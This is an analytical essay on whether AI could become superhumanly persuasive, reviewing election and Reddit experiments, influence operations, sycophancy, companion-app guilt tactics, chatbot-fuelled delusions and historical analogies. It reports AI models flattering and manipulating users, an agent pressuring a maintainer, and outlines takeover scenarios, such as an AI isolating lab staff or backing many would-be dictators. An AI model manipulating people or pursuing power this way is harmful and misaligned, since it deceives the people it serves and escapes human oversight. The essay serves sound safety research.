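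Text messages are a better test, because some campaigns had chatbots hold conversations with voters. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At these rates, texting a million people would produce 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If one in ten of those conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain 170 to 340 votes. That success rate would be remarkable for a canvasser, but the change would be too small for any poll to detect.

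### Attention and reach

Simon had made a similar argument two months before the election. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The saving is useful, but much smaller than we might expect given that the text itself costs almost nothing.

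Experiments during real election campaigns also have this problem. Months before the 2024 presidential election, David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, helped test a chatbot that tried to change people's choice of candidate. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), he says that conversations of about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. But the comparison assumes that people have the conversation. An ad can reach someone waiting for a football match to resume, and few of those viewers would choose to spend six minutes debating a campaign's chatbot.

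Tadepalli mentions other ways experiments are easier than real life. He suspects that people who volunteer to discuss a topic hold their views about it less strongly than others do, and that participants treat the model as a trustworthy source by default.

The argument about reach applies mainly to persuaders who have to approach strangers, but people already go to chatbots for advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. About half of American adults say they use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them. A developer that wanted to influence voters would have a much larger willing audience than any campaign.

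*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that a powerful AI could influence its target's allies, constituents and social media as well as the target, so that avoiding it might be impossible. This is a prediction about future systems, and it assumes that they will already have a great deal of access.

### Weak detection, slow adoption and concealed use

Some AI influence may escape notice. A voter told NHPR that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" about the AI ads he had seen, but he couldn't have had that thought about a convincing one. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has changed their mind because of a comment from an unknown account. This test has the same weakness, because a person who did so might never learn that a machine wrote the comment.

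Conversations with chatbots are even harder to study than comments. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that only the user sees them, so journalists and watchdogs can't expose a misleading message as they could a television ad. Its claim that nobody ever audits them is too strong, since developers can and do search their own records.

Campaigns may also not have learned to use the technology yet. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI texting, mostly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting industry expect AI to transform it, while others think political texts are an annoying and limited tool that AI won't improve. Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation for one election,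 but it will become less convincing if campaigns with years of experience still see no benefit, especially since they adopted AI-made video so quickly.

Concealment makes this influence harder to measure. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The Wesleyan Media Project says its count is almost certainly too low.

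It isn't clear that hiding the use of AI makes it more persuasive, though. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. People may react differently when they care about the answer, but a manipulator might do better by being open about using AI.

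These replies explain how strong influence could exist without our seeing it, but they aren't evidence that it does. Tadepalli is right that those who believe it exists should be able to point to some evidence.

### Influence operations

Tadepalli's other main example is covert propaganda. OpenAI's first report on the misuse of its models for this purpose described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Many of them got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

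OpenAI published that report in May 2024, so the operations used much weaker models than those that later beat expert debaters. The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. An operation scores 2 if its posts appear on several platforms without leaving their original communities, or reach several communities on one platform. An operation could score 6 by provoking a government response, even if it persuaded nobody.

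Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts and to decide when each one should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but the operators seem to have wanted long-term engagement instead, so limited spread would not show that they had failed.

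Counts of accounts, posts and replies can't measure persuasion, because there is no control group. They show that someone wanted to influence the public, an intent that is often unclear in other cases. Attempts to influence one person are easier to judge. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

### How good are current models?

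Linch's best guess is that AI is currently more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. He accepts that models beat experts at narrow tasks in experiments, and he thinks experiments may understate the models' abilities. But he gives more weight to his overall impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world, and says he is moderately uncertain.

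Linch's estimate depends a lot on his very broad definition of persuasion, under which a model that is excellent at debating by text could still be mediocre overall. The estimate doesn't show whether a chatbot could talk a particular person into something during a long conversation.

His impression of real-world effects also combines several quantities: how many people use AI to persuade, how many others they reach, how many of those listen, and how much each listener changes. If any of these is small, the total effect will be small, so a small total doesn't show that the AI lacks skill. The lack of field evidence is a good reason to expect limited influence on elections in the near future, but a weaker reason to doubt the laboratory measurements of skill. Elections are also an imperfect guide to the threat model, because a candidate needs many votes and an AI might need only a few helpers.

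### The covert experiment on Reddit

One field experiment, on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, reported a very large effect. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster can award it a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum without telling its users or moderators. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and compared three methods. In the simplest, they gave the model only the post it was answering. In the second, they first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In the third, they trained a model on comments that had won deltas.

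The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that AI comments won deltas about 17% of the time with the simple method, 18% with personal details and 9% with the specially trained model, compared with about 3% for human comments. The personalised comments ranked at the 98th percentile among the forum's most successful human persuaders.

The study raises serious ethical objections because the users hadn't agreed to take part and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Linch recounts that the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. They defended the study as important to society and said they had checked every comment before posting it. After the moderators made the study public in April 2025,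 the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team decided not to publish.

The results therefore never went through peer review. The comparison with human comments also has several problems:

- The human comments included hasty ones by people who may not have cared about winning a delta, whereas every AI comment was a deliberate attempt to persuade.
- Invented personal experience may be very persuasive, and honest commenters can't use it.
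- A delta doesn't show how far someone's view moved, or whether the change lasted.
- The authors had asked strangers to change their minds, so the AI didn't have to compete for their attention.

Linch reasonably thinks the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI that wanted to cause harm would also lie. But the experiment doesn't solve the problem that Simon and Tadepalli describe, since few people outside such a forum ask to be persuaded.

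OpenAI ran a safer test with posts from the same forum, reported in its *o1 System Card* (2024). Models wrote replies that nobody posted, and paid contractors rated how persuasive they were compared with human replies. According to Linch, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. He takes the gap between this and the 98th percentile as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do.

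The two percentiles measure different things, however.

| | University of Zurich | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The author of the post | Paid contractors |
| Success | Winning a delta | A higher rating for persuasiveness |
| Comparison | The AI's success rate with those of individual people | One AI reply with one human reply |
| AI | Three models, with personal details | GPT-4o alone |

The third row alone could account for most of the gap. Suppose ratings of individual replies have a standard deviation of 1, for both people and the AI. For the AI's replies to beat randomly chosen human replies 78% of the time, their average rating must be about 1.09 higher than the human average (0.77 × √2). But people's averages differ less than single replies do, because everyone writes some good replies and some bad ones. If those averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the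 AI's average is 2.2 standard deviations above the average person's, which is between the 98th and 99th percentiles. So the same level of skill could produce both results.

Both tests used models from 2024, so they are mainly of historical interest. Newer models may be more persuasive, but developers have changed how readily their models will lie about who they are.

### Influence through error

A chatbot can influence people without being skilled at persuasion and without anyone intending it, most simply by making mistakes. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

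Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers to these questions, and ChatGPT in one in ten. Yet Anthropic's models were among the most persuasive in the experiments described earlier. Anthropic objected that the researchers had used a direct connection to the model for part of the study, which might have bypassed some safeguards. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results. If the researchers are right, a model's ability to persuade is a poor predictor of how often it will mislead people by accident.

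Other people can also influence what a chatbot tells its users. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transport board near Denver who was running in an election that chatbots didn't recognise. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that the chatbots would find them. A less honest candidate might plant misleading information in the same way, and a chatbot could repeat it without having any goal of its own.

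### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

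OpenAI had added a training reward based on whether users gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the company thinks the new reward weakened others that had kept sycophancy in check. The model had learned what pleased users, but the change doesn't show that it had become more intelligent. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this result, and the company was able to reverse it within days by restoring an earlier version.

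OpenAI's account describes the model's behavior but doesn't measure its influence on people. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured such effects in two experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers as better and trusted it more. A model can therefore change what people intend to do by agreeing with them, which requires much less skill than changing their minds about a policy.

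### Attachment to companion chatbots

People have become attached to very simple programs. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist mostly by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and some compared it to losing a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The reaction suggests that these users' attachment did not depend mainly on the model's capability.

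Companies can use this attachment deliberately. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the responses used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Writing a guilt trip takes little intelligence, so the design of the apps and the money their makers earn when users stay seem to explain this behaviour better than the capability of the models does.

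The effects of long-term use are harder to measure. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

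### Delusions

Some people have developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots, for example that they had made a great scientific discovery or that the chatbot was conscious and had chosen them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people.

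This figure doesn't measure how many delusions ChatGPT caused or worsened. Some people with psychosis would show signs of it in conversation with anyone. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or follow people from before they started using it.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested how eight models respond to a user who is becoming more deluded, using 16 scripted scenarios with 12 user messages each. The models went along with the delusions more often than they challenged them, and they suggested getting help in only about a third of the places where it was appropriate. Because the models differed widely, the researchers concluded that making models bigger won't by itself make them safe in this respect.

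Because the users were scripted, the test shows how models respond to delusions, not how those responses affect people. It also doesn't show any intent to deceive. A model that agrees with nearly everything will agree with a delusion too, and it may strongly influence someone who has stopped talking to anybody else.

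## Extrapolating from exceptional people to superhuman AI

The models in these experiments are much less capable than the system in the threat model, so people often argue about that system from history instead. Some cite cult leaders, con artists and conquerors as evidence of how much influence one person can have, and expect an AI to have more. Others reply that the most powerful people have rarely been the most intelligent.

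### Combining the best persuaders

Scott Alexander takes the first view in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a commentary on a scenario he helped write about the near future of AI. He treats charisma as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others, and sees no reason why a superintelligent AI couldn't learn it too. He says it could at the very least combine the different charismatic skills of Bill Clinton, Otto von Bismarck, Steve Jobs and Taylor Swift.

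How much an AI would gain from imitating many exceptional persuaders depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 5% of the public. If they all appeal to the same people, an AI that could imitate all ten would still win over only 5%. If each person's responses to the ten are statistically independent, the AI would win over about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and if no two persuaders appeal to the same person, 50%. Alexander expects the audiences to differ, and tells readers who wouldn't have fallen for Jobs to think of their favourite writer instead. But the audiences may overlap, because someone who joins one cult may be the sort of person who would have joined another.

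The AI would also have to work out which style suits each person, and a bad first attempt might spoil the second. But it could use Clinton's style with one person and Jobs's with another, while a politician speaking in public has to choose one. Some of these people's influence didn't come from skill. Bismarck had the Prussian army behind him, which an AI would not gain by imitating his letters perfectly.

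Alexander also doubts that the best human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible. He compares Clinton to the sprinter Usain Bolt. If nothing could move faster than 15 miles an hour, many good runners would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. A few people do stand out in both running and charisma, so he thinks they are the extremes of a very large population.

This makes it unlikely that Clinton is exactly at the limit, but we can't infer from it how far beyond him the limit is. The argument also assumes that charisma follows a bell curve, which nobody can check without a scale for measuring charisma. Alexander is fairly cautious about the conclusion. He says the scenario's writers only "weakly" predicted superhuman persuasion, and that leaving it out would change little in the story.

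### Patel's argument from powerful people

Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, if intelligence means skill with abstract ideas. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority.

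Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. A person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does, though richer countries also have better schools and healthcare, which may raise test scores. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everybody.

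He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but doubts that training a model to write code will produce them. Experiments that compare models test this more directly than historical examples can, and their results are mixed.

One reader asked Patel whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If they couldn't, intelligence matters for gaining power, even though other traits also matter. In a reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader pointed out that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI could work together. If they did, a single AI might have the advantages Patel attributes to groups. But the copies couldn't make themselves legitimate, because legitimacy depends on what other people accept.

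### Hitler's speeches

Hitler is probably the most commonly cited example of someone who talked his way to power. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking, and March 1933, he made 455 public appearances before a total of at least 4.5 million people. The Nazi share of the vote rose from less than 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared places that Hitler visited with places that he didn't, to find out whether his speeches caused this rise. The party sent him where it expected to do well, which would make a simple comparison misleading. They therefore estimated how likely each place was to get a visit, from information such as the size of its electorate and its distance from an airfield. They matched each place he visited with similar places he could have visited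 but didn't, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. They excluded areas neighbouring his visits, since people there might have travelled to hear him.

The speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote in the parliamentary elections. They helped in the presidential runoff of April 1932, after an unusually short and one-sided campaign, but Hitler lost to Paul von Hindenburg. In a press release from the Hertie School, where Munzert worked, the researchers say that Hitler's charisma mattered less than the economic and political conditions of the time.

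Ohr (1997), in *Nationalsozialistische Versammlungspropaganda und Wahlerfolg der NSDAP*, cites evidence from 226 communities that the party's meetings were associated with a higher Nazi vote, but warns that it is risky to conclude that the meetings caused it. The meetings included local party events as well as Hitler's own appearances, so the association may reflect good organisation more than Hitler's talent.

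Comparing places can't detect influence that reached the whole country at once, for example through newspapers. It also can't measure Hitler's influence over the other leaders of his party, which may have mattered more than his effect on crowds. But even in July 1932, more than 60% of voters voted for other parties. Hitler became chancellor because Hindenburg appointed him, on the advice of politicians who thought they could control him.

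There seems to be no record of anyone testing Hitler's intelligence, but the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the Nazi leaders who stood trial at Nuremberg. Julius Streicher, who had published a notorious antisemitic newspaper, had the lowest IQ, at 106, while the radio propagandist Hans Fritzsche scored 130. These two cases show little beyond the fact that someone with an ordinary IQ could become a propagandist.

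### Recruits to the Unification Church

The Unification Church converted few of the people who attended its introductory programmes, despite cults' reputation for being able to convert almost anyone. *Psychological induction into the large-group*, a 1980 study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, followed people through the church's 21-day introductory workshops. After the first two days, 71% left. The 9% who eventually joined had weaker ties to people outside the church than those who dropped out later in the workshops. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that, of 1,000 people who attended the church's overnight programmes in 1979, fewer than 4% were members two years later.

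These percentages are high for a decision that can take over someone's life, but everyone in both studies had already agreed to attend. If one in 100 people had accepted the recruiters' invitation (an invented figure), a 9% success rate would mean nine recruits for every 10,000 people invited.

A church can grow at that rate because it doesn't matter much who joins. An AI that needed to get into a particular laboratory might have only six people to choose from. If each had a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would give in would be about 6%. The AI might improve those odds by first cutting someone off from friends and family, but that takes time, and the friends and family might notice.

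*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about how an AI might gain power through people, treats delusions involving chatbots as clear evidence that existing models can "hack" humans. It acknowledges that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but predicts that smarter models will affect others too. Another post, *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, is more skeptical, noting that such cases are fairly rare and that the online forums where people discuss them may attract unusually susceptible people.

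### Cortés and the conquerors who failed

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had overthrown the Aztec Empire. In a 2020 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on the scenario Alexander discusses, uses Cortés as a precedent for an AI takeover. His other examples are Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo thinks the three men succeeded because their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', though not by much. All three knew how to win allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. He argues that an AI would only need a similar advantage in cunning over its opponents, not the ability to talk anyone into anything.

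Cortés depended on allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. But many of those warriors' cities already resented Aztec rule, so he didn't have to talk them into wanting a rebellion. Other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs or remained neutral, and some joined him and then left. Smallpox also killed huge numbers of people during the war. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, historians explain the conquests by a combination of factors, including the Spaniards' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions among their opponents.

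We know almost nothing about how intelligent Cortés was. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* reports that he left the University of Salamanca after two years, which could mean many things. Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors' cunning came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. If so, their success is evidence for the value of experience. Kokotajlo only suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits.

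Kokotajlo expects readers to accuse him of choosing only successful conquerors. He answers that three such men from the same small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures. One conquistador who did fail, and whom nobody cites as a precedent for an AI takeover, is Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the Spanish force that tried to arrest Cortés in 1520. In 1528 he landed in Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons and experience as other conquistadors, and only four of the men survived.

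### How many people with the same traits fail?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers another answer to the objection that history's great persuaders were lucky. It points out that open scheming for supreme power is rare in general but much more common among dictators, which suggests that the scheming helped. It probably did, but scheming can greatly raise a person's chance of becoming a dictator and still nearly always fail.

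Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million have an unusually ruthless desire for power. One person becomes dictator, and there is a 50% chance that this person is one of the 1,000. Each of them then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming dictator, while anyone else's chance is about 1 in 20 million. The trait makes success about 10,000 times more likely, yet at least 999 of the 1,000 people who have it never become dictator. Someone who studied only dictators would see how common the trait is among them but miss everyone else who has it.

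The essay proposes that an AI could deal with these odds by backing many ambitious people at once and dropping those who made no progress. It could also wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. But candidates in the same country would compete for the same position, and anyone the AI dropped might reveal its help. Backing all 1,000 would give the AI only a 50% chance of including the winner, unless its help improved their prospects. The plan therefore works much better if the AI is already skilled at gaining power, and the historical examples were supposed to show that it would be.

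### What a modest correlation implies

Even if intelligence makes people more persuasive, we shouldn't expect the best persuaders to be geniuses. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and persuasive skill is .25, which is close to the figure for leadership and well above the one for sales. If both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average, a person's expected score on one is .25 times their score on the other.

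Someone with an IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average, so their expected persuasive skill is 0.25 × 4 = 1 standard deviation above average. That is better than 84% of people, which is good but not remarkable. A one-in-a-million persuader is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in persuasive skill, so their expected intelligence is 0.25 × 4.75 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 118. About 95% of such persuaders would have IQs between 89 and 146.

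| Correlation | Expected IQ of a one-in-a-million persuader | Expected persuasive skill of someone with an IQ of 160 (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| .10 | 107 | 0.4 |
| .25 | 118 | 1.0 |
| .50 | 136 | 2.0 |
| .80 | 157 | 3.2 |

Patel's observation that powerful people aren't the most intelligent is therefore what we would expect if the correlation between intelligence and power were anywhere well below 1. It is evidence against a very strong relationship among people, but we can't use it to tell a modest relationship from none.

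A modest correlation can also make a large difference at the extremes. With a correlation of .25, about 1.9% of people with an IQ of 160 would be at least 3 standard deviations above average in persuasive skill, compared with 0.1% of people with an IQ of 100, a roughly 20-fold difference. Most people that persuasive would still have fairly ordinary IQs, because such IQs are so much more common.

### Minds outside the human range

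The correlation between intelligence and persuasive skill describes only how people differ from one another, so it can't tell us how persuasive a superhuman machine would be. The most persuasive of 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. If the same calculation did apply to machines, then with a correlation of .25, a machine would need to be about 25 standard deviations above average in intelligence to match that person, which is an IQ of roughly 480. A sceptic could point out how slowly persuasive skill rises in this calculation, and someone worried about AI could point out that it never stops rising, but both would be applying the correlation beyond the human differences it describes.

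The correlation between intelligence and persuasive skill depends both on how much intelligence helps and on how much people differ in other things that affect persuasion, such as looks, voice, confidence and upbringing. With a correlation of .25, differences in intelligence account for only about 6% of the variation in persuasive skill (0.25²). If people differed half as much in everything else, the correlation would rise to about .46, even though a given gain in intelligence would add exactly as much persuasive skill as before. So even if the correlation among people is weak, a gain in intelligence much larger than the differences among people could still greatly increase persuasive skill.

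Studies of people can't show whether intelligence beyond the human range would make someone more persuasive. They compare IQs of perhaps 80 to 145, and we would observe the same correlation in that range whether persuasive skill levelled off at an IQ of 200 or kept rising. It would also be a mistake to treat a machine as a person with a very high IQ. Strength may only modestly predict how much earth a person can dig in a day, because technique and stamina also matter, but we can't infer from this how much an excavator can dig.

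### Advantages that no human persuader has

An AI could surpass the best human persuaders without understanding people any better than they do. The most obvious reason is that it can do more in the same time. An AI can run thousands of conversations at once and write more in each than a person could, whereas Cortés could negotiate with only one city at a time. A con artist has to sleep and can keep up only a few false friendships, but an AI doesn't tire and could answer every message from every target within seconds, for months.

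Records of what worked may matter more. Suppose one way of opening a conversation succeeds 1.0% of the time and another succeeds 1.2% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a persuader needs to try each about 43,000 times. The professional canvassers in the experiment described earlier had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, too few to learn this from experience. An AI that held 100,000 conversations a day could learn it in a day. This works only when success is common enough to count and quick to observe, as with donations. It would help much less in trying to recruit one particular scientist over a year.

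An AI also doesn't have to protect a personal reputation. A swindler whose name appears in the newspapers has to move to another town, while an AI can open a new account. But a good reputation is one of a persuader's most useful assets, and a new account doesn't come with one. Copies of the same model may also share a bad reputation. If thousands of them use the same trick, exposing one case can warn everybody. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a similar objection from a friend of the author, that people adapt to new forms of manipulation in a way that software doesn't.

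Human persuaders have some advantages over AI. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* noted that Charles Manson controlled his followers partly through drugs and power games, and that the same words have a different effect when they come from a large, frightening man. An AI can produce convincing voices and video, but it would need a human accomplice to drug someone.

### Small differences between people and the limit of persuasion

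If even the best people differ little in how persuasive they are, they might seem to have all reached the limit. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the spread between persuaders was only about 0.7 points. By Alexander's own reasoning about runners, such a narrow spread should mean that something is limiting everyone.

The AI in those experiments moved opinion by 13.9 points, 5.6 points more than the average elite debater did before coaching. That gap is eight times the spread among the debaters. If persuasive skill followed a bell curve with that average and spread, fewer than one person in a quadrillion would match the AI. Anyone who had tested only people might have concluded that moving opinion by 13.9 points was impossible.

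The debaters were held back mostly by a limit on people, not on their audience. Even the best debater can't write 300 relevant words in under a second, so this limit keeps human persuaders at a similar level but doesn't affect a machine. Similarly, medieval scribes may all have copied books at roughly the same speed, but nobody could have predicted the speed of a printing press from theirs.

The experiment therefore shows that a persuader can outdo the best people in a 14-minute text conversation, at least if it can write as much as the AI did. The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive than the AI a persuader could be.

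## Data that would test the claim

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so any test of the claim has to extrapolate from persuaders that already exist. The extrapolation would be more reliable if researchers knew which of the four curves fits those persuaders best. To find out, they need experiments that change the persuader's intelligence or the target's resistance and as little else as possible. They also need to say beforehand what each result would mean.

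### How many conversations a study of people needs

To test the claim in people, researchers could give several hundred volunteers an intelligence test, have each of them try to persuade many randomly assigned strangers, and check whether the volunteers with higher scores change more minds.

The difficulty is noise. How far someone's opinion moves depends mostly on that person, so a few conversations reveal little about the persuader. The reliability of a persuader's average result is:

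*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*)

Here *t* is the between-persuader spread, *s* is the standard deviation of one persuader's results from conversation to conversation, and *n* is the number of conversations each persuader has. If *t* = 2 and *s* = 15 points, for example, ten conversations give a reliability of 4 / (4 + 22.5) = 0.15, so 85% of the variance in persuaders' averages is due to chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about 131 conversations.

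Published data suggest that the real task is harder. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a spread of only 0.7 points, and their margins of error imply noise of roughly 20 points per conversation.

| Spread (*t*) | Noise (*s*) | Reliability after 10 conversations | Conversations needed for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (illustrative) | 15 (illustrative) | 0.15 | 131 |
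| 2.1 (implied for selected laypeople) | 20 | 0.10 | 212 |
| 0.7 (all groups combined) | 20 | 0.01 | 1,905 |

Researchers need high reliability to pick out the best individual, but they can estimate a correlation with IQ more efficiently by recruiting more people and having each hold fewer conversations. Suppose the true correlation is .30 and the intelligence test has a reliability of .9. With the illustrative values, an 80% chance of detecting the correlation takes 136 persuaders with 131 conversations each, or nearly 18,000 conversations. With ten conversations each, it takes 640 persuaders but only 6,400 conversations. If the spread is really 0.7 and the noise 20, the ten-conversation design takes about 8,000 persuaders and 80,000 conversations.

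The tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people held 9,475 conversations came close to this design. It would have tested the claim if the entrants had also taken a short intelligence test, although an elimination tournament leaves few conversations to analyze for those who lose early.

After correction for reliability, a correlation of .20 or more would support the claim about people, and a confidence interval entirely below .10 would count against it. To test manipulation specifically, researchers could limit each persuader to honest argument in half the conversations and permit any tactic in the rest. If the claim is true, more intelligent people should gain more from the extra freedom.

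### Results that would separate the curves

AI models cover a much wider range of capability than people do, so they are better suited to telling the curves apart.

| Curve | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Each doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points, even among the strongest models | The strongest models gain clearly less per doubling than weaker ones |
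| Saturating | Gains shrink towards a limit, and new models stay below it | A new model clearly exceeds the limit estimated from older ones |
| Threshold | Effects are flat on both sides of a sudden jump | Effects rise steadily across the whole range |
| Gap-dependent | A model has less effect on targets with more knowledge or better advice | Raising the targets' resistance makes no difference |

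A wide range of models matters more than a large number of participants. In the earlier example, the logarithmic and saturating curves differ by only 0.4 points at a capability of 8, but by 4.4 points at 64. With noise of 20 points, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect the smaller difference, but only about 320 for the larger one. For the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues have already post-trained models identically across a roughly 5,000-fold range of training compute.

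A stricter test would be to fit both curves to existing models and publish each curve's prediction for the next model before its release. Predicting a new result is much harder than finding a curve that fits old data.

No experiment on current models can rule out a threshold higher than any of them has reached. But researchers can look for the hidden flaws in human minds that Yudkowsky predicts. A system that tries thousands of messages might find one that works on nearly everybody. If the best of 10,000 messages is barely better than the best of 100, either such flaws are rare or the system isn't capable enough to find them.

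### Varying capability and little else

The most informative comparison would use at least four models from one family, with the same post-training. Openly available models would work best, because researchers can do the post-training themselves. Each model should argue under several prompts, since GPT-5 ranked first with one prompt and last with another.

Researchers should compare the persuasiveness of stronger and weaker models twice, once with length and speed held equal and once without limits. If the stronger models are more persuasive in both conditions, they are more persuasive per word, which would be good evidence that capability brings skill. If they are more persuasive only without limits, their advantage comes from producing a larger amount of relevant material. If they are not more persuasive in either condition, that would cast serious doubt on the claim about existing models.

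Another design varies how much a single model reasons before it replies. Many current models write out private reasoning first, and users can often set how much. Changing that setting doesn't change the model's knowledge or post-training. Researchers would have to make every reply take the same time to arrive, so that participants couldn't tell the settings apart. If each doubling of reasoning raises persuasion by about the same number of points, persuasion looks like a search problem that benefits from more computation. If more reasoning adds nothing, the differences between models probably come from their knowledge or their habits in conversation. Extra reasoning might also make a model more likely to refuse, so researchers should count refusals separately from failed attempts to persuade.

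A third experiment would compare a small model trained to persuade with a larger one without that training. The small Llama in the *Levers* experiments used a reward model built from GPT-4o. A fairer test would use a reward model no larger than the small model, and would also train the large model the same way. If training helps the small model more, the large one may already have most of the skill or be near a limit. If it helps the large model more, capability makes persuasion easier to learn, and developers could quickly produce a very persuasive system once they decided to.

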